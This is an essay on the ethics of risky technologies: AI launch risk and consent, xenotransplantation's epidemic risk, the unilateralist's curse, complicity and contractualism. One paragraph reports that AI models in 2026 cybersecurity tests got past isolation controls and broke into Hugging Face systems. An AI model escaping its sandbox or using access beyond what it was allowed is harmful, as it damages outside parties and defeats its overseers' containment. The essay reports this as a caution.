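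Other surveys find less support for stopping AI development. YouGov asked 2,051 American adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. They wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

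How many people are worried depends heavily on the question. The 2025 Yahoo survey found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a later Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People who would call extinction somewhat likely may not call the risk high, so the two results don't show that concern has fallen.

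Nearly all of this evidence is American, but Häggström's standard applies to the whole world. One exception is an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from November 2026, which asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% said justified and 31% said exaggerated. The share who said justified rose with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. By Bostrom's calculations, older people have the most to gain from an early launch, but in Russia at least they don't seem less afraid of the technology. In the American poll by AP-NORC, young people were more concerned.

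None of the reported questions is about accepting a stated chance that everyone dies in exchange for a much longer life. The answers show that most Americans want more caution, but not whether a majority would accept the shared-gain device at a 1% risk, or at one in a million.

Even a poll that asked exactly that question would not amount to consent. Respondents give an opinion, often in a few seconds and with little information, and they don't think they are authorising anything. Even if they did, 2,000 people couldn't authorise it for the other 8 billion. But polls can undermine a claim to have people's consent. A developer who says the public tacitly accepts the risk, or would accept it if asked, has to explain why so many people say they want the work to slow down.

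### The people who die waiting

If most people would choose a delay, those who die during it can make the same complaint as an outvoted minority, that they never consented to wait. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day. Suppose one of the nine willing patients in the ward dies while the staff are still trying to persuade the tenth. It seems unfair to give the tenth patient a veto over the gas but give the patient who died no veto over the delay.

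Only the shared-gain device raises this problem, since the private-gain device would not have saved these people. It is impossible to give everyone a veto over both launching and waiting, because one of the two must happen and somebody will object to each. So a defender of consent has to explain why launching needs people's permission when waiting doesn't.

The usual explanation is that withholding a rescue differs from imposing a danger. Suppose a chemist could make a drug to save a dying woman, but making it had a 1% chance of blowing up her town. If the townspeople refuse to let him try, she dies without having agreed to their refusal. But they haven't killed her, and they don't need her permission to stay safe. If the chemist goes ahead anyway and the town explodes, he has killed them. On this view, people need someone's consent to endanger her, but they don't need it to refuse a risk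 to themselves that might save her.

This explanation is plausible, but it is weaker when the delay comes from a government ban. Someone who stops a willing lifeboat crew from reaching a drowning man does something much closer to killing him than someone who only fails to swim out. A ban similarly stops developers who want to launch the technology for patients who want them to. The government can reply that launching it may endanger everyone else. That is a good reason for a ban, but it means the government has to justify the ban and can't claim that it has merely done nothing.

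How much the distinction between killing and letting die matters depends on the level of risk. In the worked example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so a launch today carries 4 billion expected deaths. Suppose a successful launch would save all of the roughly 62 million people who die each year from ordinary causes. After nearly 18 years, the risk has fallen to about 7.75%. A launch then carries 620 million expected deaths, and waiting another year would prevent 62 million of them. Until then, waiting prevents more expected deaths than it allows. The people who die in those years lose something, but even someone who saw no moral difference between killing and letting die would have made them wait.

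Beyond that point, only the distinction between imposing a death and failing to prevent one can justify the delay. If imposing a death counts ten times as much, it is right to wait until the risk is below 0.8%. That takes about 22 more years, in which about 1.35 billion people would die of ordinary causes, while the expected deaths from the launch would fall by about 560 million. A person dying during that time could fairly ask why her life should count for a tenth of someone else's. The townspeople's answer, that they may refuse to let others gamble with their lives, still has some force. But it is much easier to accept when one woman is dying than when a billion people are, and when the townspeople won't need the same drug themselves.

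## Private benefits with public dangers

If the chemist's experiment blew up the town, most of the dead would have had no part in making the drug and nothing to gain from it. Their deaths would be spillover harm, which is harm from a choice that falls on people who weren't involved in making it. Economists call this an external cost, and their usual example is a factory whose smoke drifts over its neighbours. The owner pays for coal and wages but not for the harm to her neighbours' health, so she burns more coal than she would if she had to pay for that harm too.

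The same thing happens with risk. Suppose the user of the private-gain device can buy a part that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. At the American valuation of life, the part is worth $10 to her and $80 billion to the world. If it costs $1,000 and she counts only her own losses, she won't buy it. She has judged her own danger correctly, but she bears only one eight-billionth of the expected loss.

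With the shared-gain device, she stands to gain and lose about as much as a typical stranger, so her own interests are a better guide to whether she should switch it on. But they are still a poor guide to how much she should spend on safety, because she alone would pay for the safety part while other people got nearly all the protection.

### Animal organs

Doctors face a real version of this problem in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and on average 12 people die waiting each day, according to HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026). Pigs could supply many more kidneys, but a pig's organ can carry viruses into a patient who must take drugs that weaken his immune system. If one of those viruses became able to spread between people, it could kill strangers on another continent.

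In *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation: Individual benefit versus collective risk* (Bach, Fishman et al., 1998), the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and eight co-authors called for a moratorium on all xenotransplantation in humans and proposed a strategy for balancing the ethical, medical and scientific issues. Experiments had recently shown that pig retroviruses could infect human cells in the laboratory. Every pig has some of these viruses in its own DNA, so keeping the animals clean can't get rid of them. According to *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, the American drug regulator, the FDA, suspended studies for five months while researchers revised their consent forms and arranged to screen the animals and monitor the patients.

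A patient with failing kidneys could reasonably want the transplant anyway, but his consent covers only the risk to himself. *What does it take to consent to islet cell xenotransplantation?* points out that anyone could catch the infection, so some writers have proposed a "collective informed consent" or "community consent". The community at risk is the whole world, so its consent would be as hard to obtain as consent to the device. A moratorium is much easier to arrange. In 1998 it would also have deprived patients of little, since Bach and colleagues still described the scientific hurdles as "daunting".

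### A thousand small risks

Nobody knows how likely a transplant is to start an epidemic, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each transplant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an outbreak that kills a million people. Each patient then imposes 10 expected deaths on others in order to prolong one life. The chance that 1,000 such patients start at least one outbreak is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%

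and together they impose about 10,000 expected deaths.

The patient has almost no selfish reason to worry about an outbreak. Even if one were certain to kill him, the chance of it happening would add only 1 in 100,000 to his risk of death. United Therapeutics, an American company that produces pig organs, cites official figures showing that more than 40% of patients die within three years of starting dialysis if they don't get a transplant. A stranger also has little reason to object to any one operation, because it gives her a 1 in 800 million chance of dying, well below the thresholds people usually propose for negligible risks. Yet each operation causes an expected ten deaths for every life it prolongs. It would break even only if the risk of an outbreak were one in a million or less.

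A doctor who judges each case only by what that patient could gain or lose would therefore approve all 1,000. Somebody, usually a regulator, has to judge the programme as a whole.

The 1% figure assumes that the 1,000 risks are independent, but they would probably be linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the pigs carry a virus that can spread between people, and that each transplant from such pigs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak. Each patient's risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the risk from the whole programme falls to about 0.6%. Doctors can also learn from the first patients and stop if something goes wrong, which the device user can't do. In its latest kidney trial, United Therapeutics will wait 12 weeks between the first and second transplants, and independent reviewers will examine the results once six patients have each passed 12 weeks. These checks should detect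 a virus that makes people ill quickly, but they could miss one like HIV, which can spread for years before anyone notices symptoms.

### Monitoring patients for life

Slow infections are one reason for watching recipients indefinitely. American guidance recommends long-term or lifelong surveillance, stored samples from the pig and the patient, and plans for investigating any unexplained illness, according to *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation*. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* explains that family members repeatedly exposed to a recipient's blood or saliva should receive counselling and not donate blood or tissue.

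Compulsory lifelong monitoring conflicts with research participants' basic right to leave a study at any time. Some writers have proposed that transplant recipients waive this right in advance by signing a "Ulysses contract". In *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, the virologist Joachim Denner (2026) rejects the idea. He argues that such contracts are for people who expect to lose their judgement for a while, for instance during a psychiatric relapse, and a recipient who changes his mind about blood tests hasn't lost his judgement.

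Denner thinks the conflict is imaginary in any case, because anyone with a transplanted organ needs drugs and check-ups for life. A patient who stopped them would lose the organ and die, and so would no longer endanger anyone.

Denner's argument is more convincing for hearts than for kidneys. Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026) reports on Tim Andrews, an American who lived with a pig kidney for 271 days without dialysis. When it failed, he went back on dialysis, and in January 2026 he received a human kidney. Someone else in his position could survive without the pig organ and refuse further tests for pig viruses. That person would still see doctors, but the public would depend on those doctors to look for an unusual infection. Monitoring may still be needed after the organ is removed, so the argument leaves out some of the people it most needs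 to cover.

Denner also reports that the bioethicist Christopher Bobier and others ask whether we are ready for xenotransplantation at all if it is so dangerous that patients must give up the right to withdraw. Denner replies that we are, because screening has improved so much. Even without that reply, their objection is too hasty. A risk can be small enough to allow the operation and still justify regular blood tests, just as we allow driving but require a licence because it is dangerous.

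Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, say that in most circumstances a patient's close contacts shouldn't have to agree before he can join a trial, because this would transfer his decision to somebody else. They recommend telling close contacts about the risks and the symptoms to watch for. Their reason for not requiring agreement is weak because it treats the decision as the patient's own, which is doubtful when it endangers other people. A better reason is that a wife's veto would do nothing to protect the stranger who sits next to her husband on a bus. Regulators have to provide that protection.

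### What the infection record can rule out

In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a pig's heart to a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure. The pig had tested negative for a pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, but doctors detected it in the patient on day 20, according to *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation*. The heart later failed, and doctors withdrew life support on day 60.

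Denner writes that the virus contributed to the man's death but doesn't infect human cells. It multiplied inside the pig's heart and seems to have harmed him indirectly, so it could hardly have started an epidemic. But the case shows that screening can fail for ordinary reasons. The team had tested the pig with a nasal swab, although suitable tests had existed since 2016. Denner's *How Does a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, Induce a Xenozoonosis* (2025) calls the swab approach flawed.

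So far, the worst fears of 1998 have not come true. Hawthorne and colleagues report no evidence that carefully screened pigs have passed a cross-species infection to recipients or their close contacts, and no documented human infection with a pig retrovirus. Jay Fishman, who had signed the call for a moratorium, led the consultation's group on infection, which supported cautious trials. A 1999 study also found no retrovirus infection in 160 patients, although researchers had infected mice with weakened immune systems.

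These results are reassuring, but they can't rule out a small risk. If 1.9% of patients caught the virus, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no infections among 160 people. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300,000 patients with no infections. An infection is only the first step towards an outbreak, so the danger to the public is lower than these limits, but nobody knows how much lower.

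The current trials are far too small to help much with this. By September 2026, five patients had received a pig kidney from eGenesis, another American company, under a programme that gives seriously ill people access to experimental treatments. One eGenesis recipient, Molly Falco, reached a year with her pig kidney on 22 November, the longest anyone is known to have lived with one. eGenesis plans to start a 33-patient trial in early 2027. In November 2026, United Therapeutics announced the first transplant in its second kidney trial, and it is preparing a small trial of pig hearts.

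The case for safety therefore must depend on knowing how infections happen and preventing them. Breeders can raise pigs in closed herds and exclude animals with known viruses. They can also choose pigs whose retroviruses are less active, or inactivate the retroviruses by editing the pigs' genes, as eGenesis does. The pigs in United Therapeutics' newest trial have a single edit, which is meant to prevent rejection and doesn't affect retroviruses. None of these measures deals with undiscovered viruses.

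*What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation* concludes that infection does not currently appear to be a primary barrier to using pig organs, but remains the leading safety concern of both the public and people with kidney disease. The public's concern is reasonable even if the researchers are right, because most people would bear the risk without getting a kidney. *Xenotransplantation* (2025), a critical paper on the ethics of the practice, argues that failure to reduce the danger of new diseases adequately would be a decisive reason to stop the research. How low is adequate depends partly on the alternatives. Kidneys from human donors save patients without exposing anyone to a pig virus, and the bioethicist Adam Negri told the New York Times that it is probably much cheaper and easier to sign up more organ donors and encourage living donation.

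Tests meant to reveal dangers can harm outsiders too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, AI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The damage was tiny compared with an epidemic's, but it fell on a company that had no say in the tests. A developer therefore can't assume that it alone bears the risks of a technology it hasn't released.

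### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for "a touch of home" and some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought rabbits and had not, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose 20 groups could each release a technology that would do more harm than good. They all want what is best for everyone, and each studies the question independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is

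1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64%

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Similarly, the group that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimated the benefits.

| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts, if each has a 5% chance | Chance each group would need for the total to stay at 5% |
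|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% |

Selfishness makes the problem worse, because a private benefit too small to tempt most groups can still make it very likely that at least one goes ahead with a harmful project. In one version of the model, five groups estimate the value of a project whose true value is below zero by the size of a typical error in their estimates. Each has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 58%. If each group also expects a private benefit worth half a typical error, its chance of proceeding rises to 31%, and the chance that at least one proceeds rises to 84%.

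The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If 20 parties each have a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, at least one will block it 64% of the time. This is another reason not to give every person on Earth a veto over new technology.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. One way is to pool information first. Another is for each group to ask what it would conclude if it were the only one in favour. In their example, a group that is the only one able to act should do so whenever it estimates the value to be above zero. If four groups could act, each should do so only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also stresses that people who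 allow for their own fallibility mostly avoid the problem. To do that, they must know roughly how many others could act and be honest with themselves about a project they have spent years on.

A third way is to vote and accept the result, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion. But real groups read the same research and often hope for the same profits, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also make the vote much less reliable. It also matters who votes. A vote among the companies able to build a dangerous technology would leave out nearly everyone the technology endangered, and any company that had decided years earlier not to build it.

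Scientists have managed this kind of restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they settled on safety guidelines.

The main objection to the principle comes from history, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasizes their concession that the principle might not have improved on the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to dissent, so that the curse corrected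 for this hostility.

The objection is a good one against suppressing unpopular ideas and leaks, but it is much weaker when the release could kill everyone. A society can survive many harmful leaks and benefit from the good ones, but later successes can't make up for extinction.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

When several groups can act, the excuse that someone else will probably do it is much weaker than it seems. Suppose the device user knows that a rival has an identical device, also with a 1% risk, and that only one of the two will ever be used. If the rival is certain to act if she doesn't, her choice makes no difference to the expected death toll. But if the rival is only 80% likely to act, going ahead adds 16 million expected deaths.

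She might say that she is more careful than her rival. If his device has a 5% risk and he is 80% likely to use it, the world faces a 4% risk if she waits. If she acts first and he then gives up, the risk is 1%. But if the gain is private, he has no reason to give up, because her long life does nothing for him. If he is still 80% likely to go ahead, the total risk rises to nearly 5%. Acting first helps only if it removes his motive, as it might if the gain were shared, or if she can then stop him.

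Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a real version of this choice. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, but decided to tell nobody. When the war began, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

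Rotblat had good reason to fear Germany and apparently wanted nothing for himself, yet he overestimated the German threat. Developers who expect to become rich or live for centuries have an extra motive to believe that a rival is close behind. Rotblat changed course when he changed his mind about the threat. Developers who act only because of a rival should likewise be willing to stop if the rival does, and should say publicly what evidence would persuade them to stop. Developers who use their rivals as an excuse to continue also give those rivals the same excuse.

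Correctly predicting that someone else would do the harm anyway doesn't remove responsibility for doing it. A hired killer can't excuse himself, or claim a right to his fee, by proving that his client had a second killer ready, even though the victim would have died either way. This fits the ordinary view that people answer for what they do as well as for the difference it makes, though it may puzzle someone who looks only at outcomes.

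### People who add very little

A technology that threatens everyone usually needs thousands of people to build and pay for it, and most of them could say that their own part is too small to matter. This can be a mistake. In the transplant example, each patient raised the chance of an outbreak by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but that still meant 10 expected deaths. When a million or a billion lives are at stake, even a contribution far too small to notice can do serious expected harm.

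Each patient adds a danger of his own, but an AI company may replace an engineer who leaves. Suppose her company is about to launch something like the private-gain device with a 1% risk, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her resignation would lead it to cancel. Resigning would then prevent 8,000 expected deaths. She probably can't tell whether the true chance is closer to that or to zero, but with so many lives at stake, she would need to be extremely sure that resigning would make no difference before using that as a reason to stay.

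Another approach is to divide the total among the contributors. If the company has 5,000 employees, an equal share of the 80 million expected deaths is 16,000 each. If it raised $100 billion to build the device, an investor who put in $10,000 supplied one ten-millionth of the money, so her share is eight expected deaths. If a customer's $240 annual subscription was spent on the same project, his share would be about a fifth of an expected death. Every contributor's share is above zero, so the excuse can't work for everybody at once. But the figures overlap, since the same deaths are counted in both the employees' total and the investors'. Equal shares also treat a cleaner like the chief executive, who could cancel the launch.

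What people know and can change is a better guide to their responsibility. A senior engineer may have seen test results that the public has not, and can refuse to sign off on a launch or warn a regulator. An investor often knows less, but her returns may depend on the launch, and she can vote against it or sell her shares. Most users know little and only want help with tasks like writing an email. But a user who pays a company she believes is endangering everyone has a reason to switch to a safer one, particularly if switching is easy.

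Small contributors can also achieve more by acting together. A company can replace one engineer in a few weeks, but if a thousand resigned at once, it might have to postpone the launch. So even if an engineer is right that leaving alone would be useless, she has a reason to find out how many colleagues would leave with her.

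## Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

The number of expected deaths doesn't show how a risk is divided among the people who might die. Suppose 100 people each have a disease that will permanently paralyse one leg. A government can prevent this with any of four treatments, each of which carries one expected death.

| Scheme | What the treatment does | Each person's risk beforehand | Chance that anyone dies |
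|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | Gives each person a separate 1% chance of dying | 1% | 63% |
| Lottery | Kills one person at random | 1% | 100% |
| Shared fate | Has a 1% chance of killing all 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Named victim | Kills one person whose name everybody knows | 100% for her, zero for the rest | 100% |

Someone who cares only about expected deaths is indifferent between the four schemes. Most people would at least object more to the named-victim scheme than to the independent risks. The device is the shared-fate scheme with 8 billion people.

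### Complaints based on prospects

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. As Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, so many people's small complaints can't add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann.

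It is less clear what counts as a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists measure each person's complaint by her prospects before the event. Johann Frick defends this view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Rüger's article is a reply to him.

Frick's main argument starts with one patient, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. A treatment with a 99% chance of full health and a 1% risk of death is worth 9.9 to her, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would give it. The same reasoning applies to the other 99 people. Whatever happens afterwards, the government can tell each of them that it chose what was best for her on the evidence it had.

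Ex ante contractualism therefore permits the independent risks, the lottery and the shared fate. It forbids the named-victim scheme, because the victim would certainly lose 8 units so that each of the others could gain 2. In Frick's example, a virus threatens a million children, and one vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. He prefers a second vaccine that has no side effects but an independent 0.1% chance of failing for each child, even though about 1,000 of them would probably die. But he would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors knew.

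Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on knowing who would die. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one weak box, killing Zeta, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, where flying glass will permanently disfigure the people inside. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, contractualists should clearly save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, the expected value of each hostage's life is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism then favours killing the person in the weak box.

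The answer also depends on the number of hostages. On Rüger's figures, ex ante contractualism favors saving the person in the weak box if there are ten hostages, but favors killing her once there are 22. Nobody's injury is worse in the larger group, yet many minor injuries now outweigh a death, which contractualism was supposed to prevent.

The lottery has the same problem. Suppose an official has already drawn the victim's name and sealed it in an envelope. On an ex ante view, the scheme is permissible only until somebody opens the envelope. Frick allows officials to go ahead in a similar case if finding out who will die would cost too much, but opening an envelope costs nothing. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, likewise objects that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity.

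Another objection, from *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a practice was justified to a victim by her prospects beforehand, it is hard to see how being harmed gives her a new complaint.

### Complaints based on outcomes

Ex post contractualists look at how people will actually fare. If somebody is certain to die, they treat the decision as though they knew who it was. On this view, the lottery is just as bad as the named-victim scheme, because in both cases one person dies so that 99 others avoid a limp. Scanlon originally took this approach, and Sophia Reibetanz developed it in 1998. Scanlon later changed his position, crediting Frick.

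This approach avoids the problem with the envelope, but it seems to forbid too much. Francis, in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), discusses a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each. Each child's prospects are better with the vaccine. But about 100 will die, and death is grounds for a stronger complaint than a non-fatal disease, so the ex post view seems to rule the vaccine out. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine turns out not to have been in the interests of the children it kills.

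Like the vaccine, most public policy creates risks. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James describes the choice between counting actual outcomes and counting only prospects as a dilemma for contractualists. If they count actual outcomes, they can hardly justify these risks, but if they count only prospects, it becomes unclear how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen tries to combine the approaches by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

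The ex post view also has trouble when it is uncertain whether anyone will die. Francis reports that many versions treat everyone's complaint as small if there is only a small chance that anybody will be harmed. These versions rank the shared-fate scheme as the best of the four, because 99 times out of 100 nobody dies. That result is tolerable for 100 patients who all want the treatment, but worrying if we want to apply the theory to the whole of humanity.

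### One large gain against billions of small losses

The private-gain device is an even bigger problem for both approaches. At a 1% risk, the user gains an expected 1,346 years and each stranger loses an expected 146 days. If we may compare her complaint with only one stranger's at a time, hers is about 3,400 times as strong. On this measure she could use the device at any risk up to about 94%, where her expected gain and each stranger's expected loss are both about 38 years. Most ex post versions don't help at a 1% risk, because there is a 99% chance that nobody will be harmed.

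Contractualists can reply that a complaint about being endangered is stronger than one about being refused a benefit. That is plausible, but at a 1% risk the first complaint would have to be thousands of times stronger to change the result. They could instead give weight to the number of strangers, but their theory was designed to prevent that.

Frick makes a similar concession in a case about a trapped miner, Jones. The money for rescuing him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1% each, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since no other miner has nearly as strong a claim. But with 1,000 other miners, the same reduction in risk would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that if enough miners would benefit, we should let Jones die. He suggests supplementing contractualism with a separate concern for people's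 overall welfare in such cases. Rüger finds this ad hoc, because we learn little from a theory if its defenders can bring in another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Francis has a better solution. He starts from partial aggregation, the view that many serious harms can outweigh a slightly worse one, but no number of trivial harms can outweigh a death. He imagines that 8 million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of all dying together, 100 Texans face certain death, and we can protect only one group. The usual versions of both approaches favour the Texans, one because each New Yorker's claim is so small, and the other because the chance that any New Yorker will die is so small. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives on average instead of 100.

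On his view, a claim against a small risk of death must be discounted because the risk is small. But it doesn't become as trivial as a claim against a headache, because the person risks death, so we can add such claims together. In the case of the private-gain device, the 80 million expected deaths clearly outweigh the user's one life.

Francis acknowledges that partial aggregation can lead to cycles, in which we should prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Still, an occasional cycle is much easier to accept than a theory that lets one person gamble with billions of lives because the risk to each is small.

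### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

The shared-gain device raises life expectancy for everyone with 40 years left at any risk below 97%. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk in his formula could more generally represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. In the online discussion of his paper, a reader argued that this footnote undermines much of the argument.

Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would pass the same test as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. But it would kill 7.76 billion people to benefit 240 million, which the reader thought people would overwhelmingly find reprehensible.

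The reader went further and argued that the gamble is worse than the massacre. If the gamble fails, nobody is left, whereas survivors of the massacre could have children and carry on much of what people value. The reader also tried to remove other differences between the two by supposing that the survivors are chosen at random, so that everyone faces the same risk, and in clusters, so that families and friends live or die together. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should then prefer the massacre, even though it is horrible.

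Bostrom replied that the formula was meant to show only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the formula leaves out. He also suggested that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equal by every measure. And a lottery that gives everyone the same chance still produces extremely unequal results, which many egalitarians care about.

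His reply about the formula describes the paper's claims fairly. But the reader pointed out that the objection also applies to the later models, with a smaller percentage. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the simple timing model is when the risk is still 32%. In the worked example with faster progress, the launch risk is 18.6%. The massacre equivalent to that risk would kill about 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries, and hardly anyone would approve of that either.

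The distinction between killing people and allowing progress might help justify a government's decision not to ban a technology, but it doesn't help justify a developer's decision to launch one.

Bostrom is right that the massacre has more unequal results than the gamble, but this is an odd reason to prefer the gamble. The outcome of a failed gamble is equal only because everyone dies. If we could rescue 3% of people from a catastrophe that was about to kill everyone, it would be absurd to let them die for the sake of equality.

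A gamble with everyone's life can give the same average lifespan as a massacre, so a good average can't be enough to make a launch permissible. This equivalence doesn't prove that the two acts are equally wrong, because they may differ in ways the average leaves out. Many people might accept a 1% chance of dying along with everyone else in return for 1,400 years of life, but refuse to release a drug that was certain to kill 80 million people and give the rest the same long life. An ex ante contractualist has no objection to the drug if its victims are random, but an ex post contractualist does, because the drug is certain to kill somebody and the gamble will probably kill nobody.

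### The old have less to lose

So far we have assumed that everyone with a stake in the shared-gain device has 40 years left to live. In reality, an 80-year-old might have 9 years left and a 15-year-old 65, so the same calculation gives them different break-even risks.

| Years left without the launch | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
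| 9 (the 80-year-old) | 99.4% | 69% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 65 (the 15-year-old) | 95.4% | 24% |

Age makes little difference if success gives everyone 1,400 years, because even 65 remaining years are few by comparison. It matters a great deal if success adds only 20 years. At a 50% risk, the launch would then raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy from 9 years to 14.5 but cut the 15-year-old's from 65 to 42.5, so their interests would be opposed even though both would gain 20 years if it worked.

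Poverty has a similar effect. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, but one is so poor that a year of her life is half as good as a year of the other's. If success would give both 60 years at the richer person's standard, the break-even risk is 33% for the richer person and 67% for the poorer one. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

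Ex ante contractualism can no longer justify the launch as best for everyone. With a 20-year gain and a 50% risk, it would forbid the launch, because the teenager's expected loss of 22.5 years is larger than the old woman's expected gain of 5.5. With a 1,400-year gain and the same risk, both would benefit, so the conflict would disappear.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds.

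He separates this from the point that an extra year may be worth more to someone with few years left. Suppose a rich man has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so $100 would help him as much as it would help a poor man. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor man, because he is worse off overall. Similarly, a prioritarian might give an extra year to the person with the shorter life even if the year would benefit someone else just as much.

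Bostrom argues that poor people have fewer years of life to lose on average, even though the populations of poor countries are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the average number of years people have left is much smaller, but it doesn't close.

The effect of giving priority to the worse off depends on who counts as worse off. If we consider only the 80-year-old and the 15-year-old, and success adds 20 years to each life, the launch increases their total expected years at any risk below 35% when their years count equally. The limit rises to 42% if the 80-year-old's years count double and falls to 30% if the 15-year-old's do. With a gain of 1,400 years, all three limits are between 96% and 99%, so giving priority can change the result much more when the gain is modest.

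### Who has the shorter life?

Bostrom considers several ways to decide who is worse off in terms of lifespan. If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get priority, which favours an earlier launch. The young get priority if people who have lived fewer years so far count as worse off, and this favours waiting.

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count only the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. There is only enough medicine for one of them, who would then live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he is younger. Bostrom finds it more plausible to count total lifespan, which gives the two patients equal claims.

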